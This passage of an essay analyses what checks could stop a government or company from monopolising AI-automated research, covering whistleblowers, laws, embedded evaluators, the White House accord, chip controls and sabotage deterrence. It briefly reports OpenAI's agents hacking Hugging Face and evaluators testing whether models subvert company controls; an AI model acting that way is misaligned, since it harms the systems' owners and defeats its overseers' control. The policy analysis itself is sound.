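The programme also spreads access widely. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the first 278 awards went to teams from 342 institutions, which can use AI models from several developers through a shared platform. The teams usually keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, so the state has no monopoly on the new technology and it is hard for one official to keep the results to himself.

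The classified part could be very different. Jamison lists the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, among the partners and says it will focus on classified AI. Its laboratories already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and a military customer, so a government that wanted exclusive access to weapons research would already have some of what it needed. But unless the government developed its own leading models, it would have to get the AI from a company, whose executives could withhold it or ask for something in return.

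## Which checks still apply at home and abroad

The argument depends on its fifth premise, that nobody stops the controller before it can use its inventions. Soldiers and officials can refuse to help with a coup, but by then the new weapons already exist. Employees, suppliers, judges and auditors can act earlier, while the research is still going on, and foreign governments can cut off supplies, join forces or attack.

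### Staff who can refuse or report

Researchers are among the first to learn what a laboratory is making, and they can refuse to work on it or report it to the board, a regulator or a journalist. This check works only if one of them understands the project well enough to be alarmed, is willing to risk their career, and can reach someone with the power to act.

A project, like a coup plot, is easier to keep secret if fewer people know about it. If each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project known to 1,000 people has a 99% chance of being reported, but one known to 20 has less than a 10% chance. The controller of an automated laboratory could also choose which 20 people to keep, so each person's chance of reporting it would probably be lower too.

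Many people at the AI companies are at least willing to complain. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Jasmine Wang, one of the three, who had joined 1,385 others in petitioning the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of the staff of the leading AI companies. At that rate, a research staff of 20 would include about two signers, and signing a petition with a thousand colleagues is much easier than reporting an employer alone.

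The dismissals led to a dispute about how safe it is to talk to outsiders. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR when the evaluators investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues who cannot tell either may decide to keep quiet.

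AI systems could take over some of this watching. Software can read every log, which no human employee could do, and flag a project that looks like weapons development. But this monitoring is a check on the controller only if somebody else runs the software, because whoever runs it decides what it reads and who receives the warnings.

### Suppliers, investors and courts

An automated laboratory still has to buy chips, electricity, chemicals and instruments, and suppliers can refuse to deliver if they know what the customer is doing. A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens. A chipmaker cannot screen orders this way, because an order for processors looks the same whether they will be used to design batteries or missiles. Automated research might find substitutes for some supplies, though people would have to make those too.

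Investors have influence while the company needs their money, and they can demand to know its spending plans. But a monopoly on new inventions would be very good for shareholders, so they are more likely to object to waste or scandal than to dominance. They also lose influence once the inventions earn enough to pay for further research.

Courts can order a company to stop, but only if a plaintiff has evidence that it broke the law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That case had victims who could describe what had happened to them. An invention that stays inside a data centre has not yet harmed anyone, and nobody outside knows of any reason to sue.

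Lawsuits are also slow. If research runs at ten times the old pace, the company could make twenty years of progress during a two-year case. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but only on strong evidence, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

### When the government becomes the controller

A government has much more power over a company than the company's staff, suppliers or shareholders do. It can search the offices, cut off the electricity and arrest the directors. Automated research does not change this much, because the company still has no army. The government mainly has to understand what the company is doing and be willing to act, which is harder if ministers rely on the company's inventions.

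According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the American president ordered officials in June 2026 to set up a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced models before their public release. A controller that wanted exclusive use of its research systems would never release them, so it could avoid the scheme without refusing to take part.

A government that stops a company may also keep what it finds there. This is easier with an automated laboratory, because most of its knowledge is in files rather than in the heads of scientists who could leave. The government would still need technicians to run the laboratory, and perhaps a few of the original engineers.

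The American government has legal precedents for taking control of inventions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of nearly all fissile material and control over information about nuclear weapons, whoever had discovered it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. A government could therefore take over the most useful military inventions one at a time without nationalising the company.

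Courts, legislators and voters would then have to restrain the government. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The court could act this fast because the seizure was public and the owners sued at once. If a company willingly gave a president exclusive access to its research systems, and both kept this secret, nobody would be able to sue.

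### Which research systems the current laws cover

The newest AI laws could force a controller to tell the authorities something about its systems. But most of the duties these laws impose depend on how general a model is and how much computing went into training it, and neither is a good measure of how much research the model can do.

The EU AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models, meaning models on the EU market that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model that only designed alloys would probably not count as general-purpose. A company that used a model only in its own laboratories might have no duties, since it had not put the model on the market. The act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research and development,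 and AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is better suited to checking a secretive controller because it covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models. But the law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so a company would not have to report that it was getting decades ahead of everyone else. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

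New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The value of Illinois' SB 315, or any later state law, as a check would also depend on how general and how large a model must be before the law applies, and on whether it covers internal use.

A specialised system could easily stay below these limits. ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of California's threshold, and it does not hold conversations or write software. This gap matters less for now because the research systems of 2026 mostly run on large general models, which the laws cover. It would matter much more if a controller used such a model to train small specialised models and then did its research with those.

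A law could instead be based on how much research a system can do without people, whatever its size. Companies have started to assess this voluntarily. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argues that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. But a law that relies on generality and training size would not require such an assessment from the maker of a small, narrow system.

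### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors could notice some of what the missing employees would have noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions.

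Anthropic has so far opened itself to outside evaluators more than OpenAI has. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

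On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce will stay for six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and many safety researchers think the programme falls well short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Under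 a condition thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI says no standards for such evaluations exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Funding is another problem. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and that keep full editorial control. A large consultancy that helps its clients use AI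 may struggle to meet the first condition.

Even excellent evaluators might miss this danger, because most of them are looking for something else. Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice. A company could pass those tests while secretly using obedient models to design weapons. To catch it, evaluators would need to know what research projects the company is running, how much computing each one uses, and who receives the results. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to reveal some of this. But if customer data stays off limits, METR could miss a secret project for a government customer.

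### The White House accord

The main federal response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company will have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems.

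The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no formal means of enforcement. Its controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to other people's systems. They do not limit what a company may invent, how long it may keep an invention to itself, or which officials may use its research systems. The government has not promised to let anyone audit its own projects.

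The companies were still setting up the accord's checks at the end of 2026. US officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also first meet by 31 January.

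Government agencies have stronger powers than the accord gives them. Baker Botts notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has begun investigating several AI companies and can probably compel testimony and documents. A federal task force is also considering how to apply existing liability laws. These laws could help against a company that deceives customers or causes damage, but a company can get far ahead in research without doing either.

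### Sharing access to the research systems

If several independent groups could use the same research systems, none would have a head start. A legislature, a rival company or an allied government could look for the same inventions and prepare defences. They could also check claims that a new weapon was impossible or harmless. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties for this reason.

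Access to the model would not by itself make the groups equal. If the controller had ten times as much computing power as everyone else combined, it could still run ten times as many projects. It could also cut off users who displeased it, or give them a weaker version. Access would be more reliable if other parties held copies of the model and had their own computers, but thieves would then have more places to steal it from.

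Sharing also makes misuse more likely. Karnofsky warns on Cold Takes that powerful AI could become too widespread as well as too concentrated, and cites Bostrom's example of biology tools so simple that almost anyone with basic training could kill millions. Suppose each group with access has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing such a disaster. With ten groups the yearly risk is about 0.1%, but with 1,000 groups it is about 9.5%. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, so the example only shows how the risk grows with the number of groups, but that growth seems a reason to limit access to a handful of groups in the most dangerous fields.

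The best number of users therefore depends on the subject. Wide access to an AI that proves theorems or designs solar panels would do little harm, and the American Genesis Mission already gives hundreds of institutions access to models for science. For pathogen research, it would be safer to limit access to a few vetted laboratories at different institutions, record every project, and let each laboratory inspect the others' records. The laboratories could still collude, but a president or chief executive would find it harder to control several institutions than one.

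### Control of chips, equipment and materials

Foreign governments cannot subpoena the controller, but they may sell it things it needs. Withholding those things works as a check only if the controller cannot replace them in time.

Cutting off chip supplies would slow research only gradually, because the controller's existing chips would keep running for years. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, then after six months without deliveries it would have about 71% of what it had planned, and its research would continue at nearly the old speed. Cutting off chips works much better if it begins before the head start does, which fits RAND's finding that followers do better when they act early.

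At present this check mostly favors an American controller. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. These restrictions would lengthen an American controller's head start by keeping its most likely rival short of computing power. They would restrain a Chinese controller much more than an American one.

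China's best response is to restrict the supply of materials. In 2025 it restricted exports of several rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. A magnet shortage can slow missile production, though not the AI that designs the missiles. Production is already the weakest stage for a controller without general AI. The controller could build up a stockpile first, or use its research systems to design a magnet that needs no rare earths, but it would still have to test and produce the new magnet before the stockpile ran out.

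### Alliances of followers

Countries that are behind can also pool their resources. Suppose the leader owns 40% of the world's computing for AI and three followers own 20% each. Together, the followers have one and a half times as much as the leader. If they shared all their results, each could use everything the others discovered. They could also jointly pay for their own leading AI model, which few of them could afford alone.

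A good way for the leader to prevent this is to offer one follower access to its research systems in return for leaving the alliance. The leader and its new partner would then have 60% of the computing power, and the two remaining followers would have 40%. Each follower might expect another to accept such an offer and rush to accept first. If the followers also buy their chips from the leader, it can threaten to stop selling to them.

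An alliance would probably be better at defence than at research. Members could watch for new weapons together, share countermeasures, and agree to all stop supplying the leader if it cut off any one of them. Europe, Japan and South Korea have much of the equipment and many of the skilled workers that turn designs into products. A leader without general AI would have to rely on these workers or spend years training its own.

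### When a follower has reason to attack

A follower that cannot slow the leader peacefully might attack its laboratories, data centres or power supply. Pruet and colleagues consider when this would make sense by imagining two countries. One leads in AI and can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other expects to stay behind and can wait or attack.

Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits of AI come gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, because an attack would do it serious harm while waiting would not bring an unacceptable loss. But if a small lead in AI suddenly brings a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than war. A country that believes it still has time to respond is less likely to strike first.

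A simple inequality shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the follower's estimate of the chance that waiting ends in domination, D the damage domination would do, q the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking, including the leader's retaliation. Then attacking is better than waiting only if

q × p × D > C

Suppose the follower would lose 100 if dominated (D = 100) and 30 by attacking openly, and the attack has a 50% chance of working. It should attack only if it thinks the probability of domination, p, is above 60%. If it would lose as much from retaliation as from domination, the attack isn't justified at any value of p. Secret sabotage that would lose it only 2 is worthwhile when p is above 10%, even with just a 20% chance of working. A follower would therefore probably try hacking long before it considered bombing.

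On this analysis, automated research without general AI should frighten rivals less than general AI would, because new aircraft or interceptors take years to build and the leader would gain gradually. The exception is a sudden leap by "spiky" AI in finding missiles or breaking codes, which would need little construction. A rival would not know whether such a leap had happened, so it might act on suspicion.

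### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, turns this threat into a plan for stability called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state tries to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They can start with spying, then secretly interfere with the training of AI models, then launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. Knowing this should deter every major power from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

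Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. A nuclear state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to strike before the dangerous AI exists and guess how close it is. The states might never agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, since the same data centre can serve hospitals and weapons designers. And a leading state with nuclear weapons might treat the bombing of its data centres as the start of a war.

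Automated research would make some sabotage harder. Training a large model has usually used many thousands of closely connected chips for months, and those chips are a good target. Once the model is trained, copies of it can do research separately in many data centres. An attacker would have to damage most of these, including some in allied countries. It might do better to attack the robotic laboratories or the first factory, which are harder to duplicate.

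On the other hand, even temporary sabotage can erase a lead. With a speed-up factor of 10, each month in which the leader's research falls back to the human pace leaves the technological gap nine months smaller than it would have been. An interruption of six months would remove a head start of the same length, provided the rival's own work continues. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and estimates of the resulting delay range from months to a couple of years. That was a modest setback for a programme that had already lasted decades, but a delay of that length would cancel most of the head starts that recent lags between AI models suggest.

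The leader could also sabotage its rivals. Automated research would probably make it better at hacking than they are, and delaying their AI would lengthen its head start. If states routinely sabotaged each other, the strongest might therefore benefit most.

### Whether outsiders would see it coming

Most foreign checks depend on some warning. In the past, major research was hard to hide because it needed many people. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the scientists were working on a bomb. An automated laboratory might have no well-known scientists whose lack of new papers would be noticed.

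Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre might be almost impossible for an adversary to see. Satellites can find large data centres and estimate their electricity use, but they can't show what the centres are calculating. A spy might get in, though automation leaves fewer people to recruit.

A new weapon must eventually be built in factories and tested in the field, which restores much of the warning lost when research happens inside a data centre. If an aircraft engine takes three years to produce and a rival notices the factory after one, the rival has two years to respond. Construction therefore gives foreign governments and the controller's own citizens another chance to act.

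A determined government can still hide much of this. The American F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the government kept it secret until 1988, testing it in a remote desert and flying it mostly at night. Dual-use factories are also hard to interpret. A plant that makes delivery drones can make military ones, so a nervous rival may assume that an ordinary factory is producing weapons.

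Software gives no such warning because it needs no factory or visible test. CNA reports that in December 2026, after AI companies had made discoveries relevant to cryptography, the American task force and the companies repeated the government's view that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Foreign governments could compare this view with the published results, but they had no way to check whether anyone had found something more powerful and kept it secret.

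### Agreements between states

A rival that could inspect the research would have less reason to attack on suspicion. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that states could go further and agree, before the race is decided, to share the gains. Two equally matched countries might promise to divide resources and territory, so that neither risked losing everything. He does not know what such an agreement would look like or whether anyone could enforce it.

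An equal split is easier to agree on before one country pulls ahead. If each of two countries has a 50% chance of winning everything, a guaranteed half is better for both, unless one of them likes to gamble. Once one country has a 90% chance, it has much less reason to accept half, though it might still offer the other country more than 10% to avoid sabotage or war.

Enforcement is harder, because the winner would have to honour the agreement after it had become too strong for anyone to force it to. Sharing as the research progresses would reduce this problem. For example, each country could station scientists in the other's laboratories and exchange results every month, or the two could jointly own data centres on neutral territory. If one side stopped cooperating, the other would know at once and would lose only the latest month's results. But both sides would have to reveal military secrets,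 which rivals that target each other with nuclear weapons may be unwilling to do.

Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, to hold a regular dialogue on AI, and that the United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel could help if a research system caused damage across a border and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. The announcements did not include inspections, limits on research or any sharing of gains.
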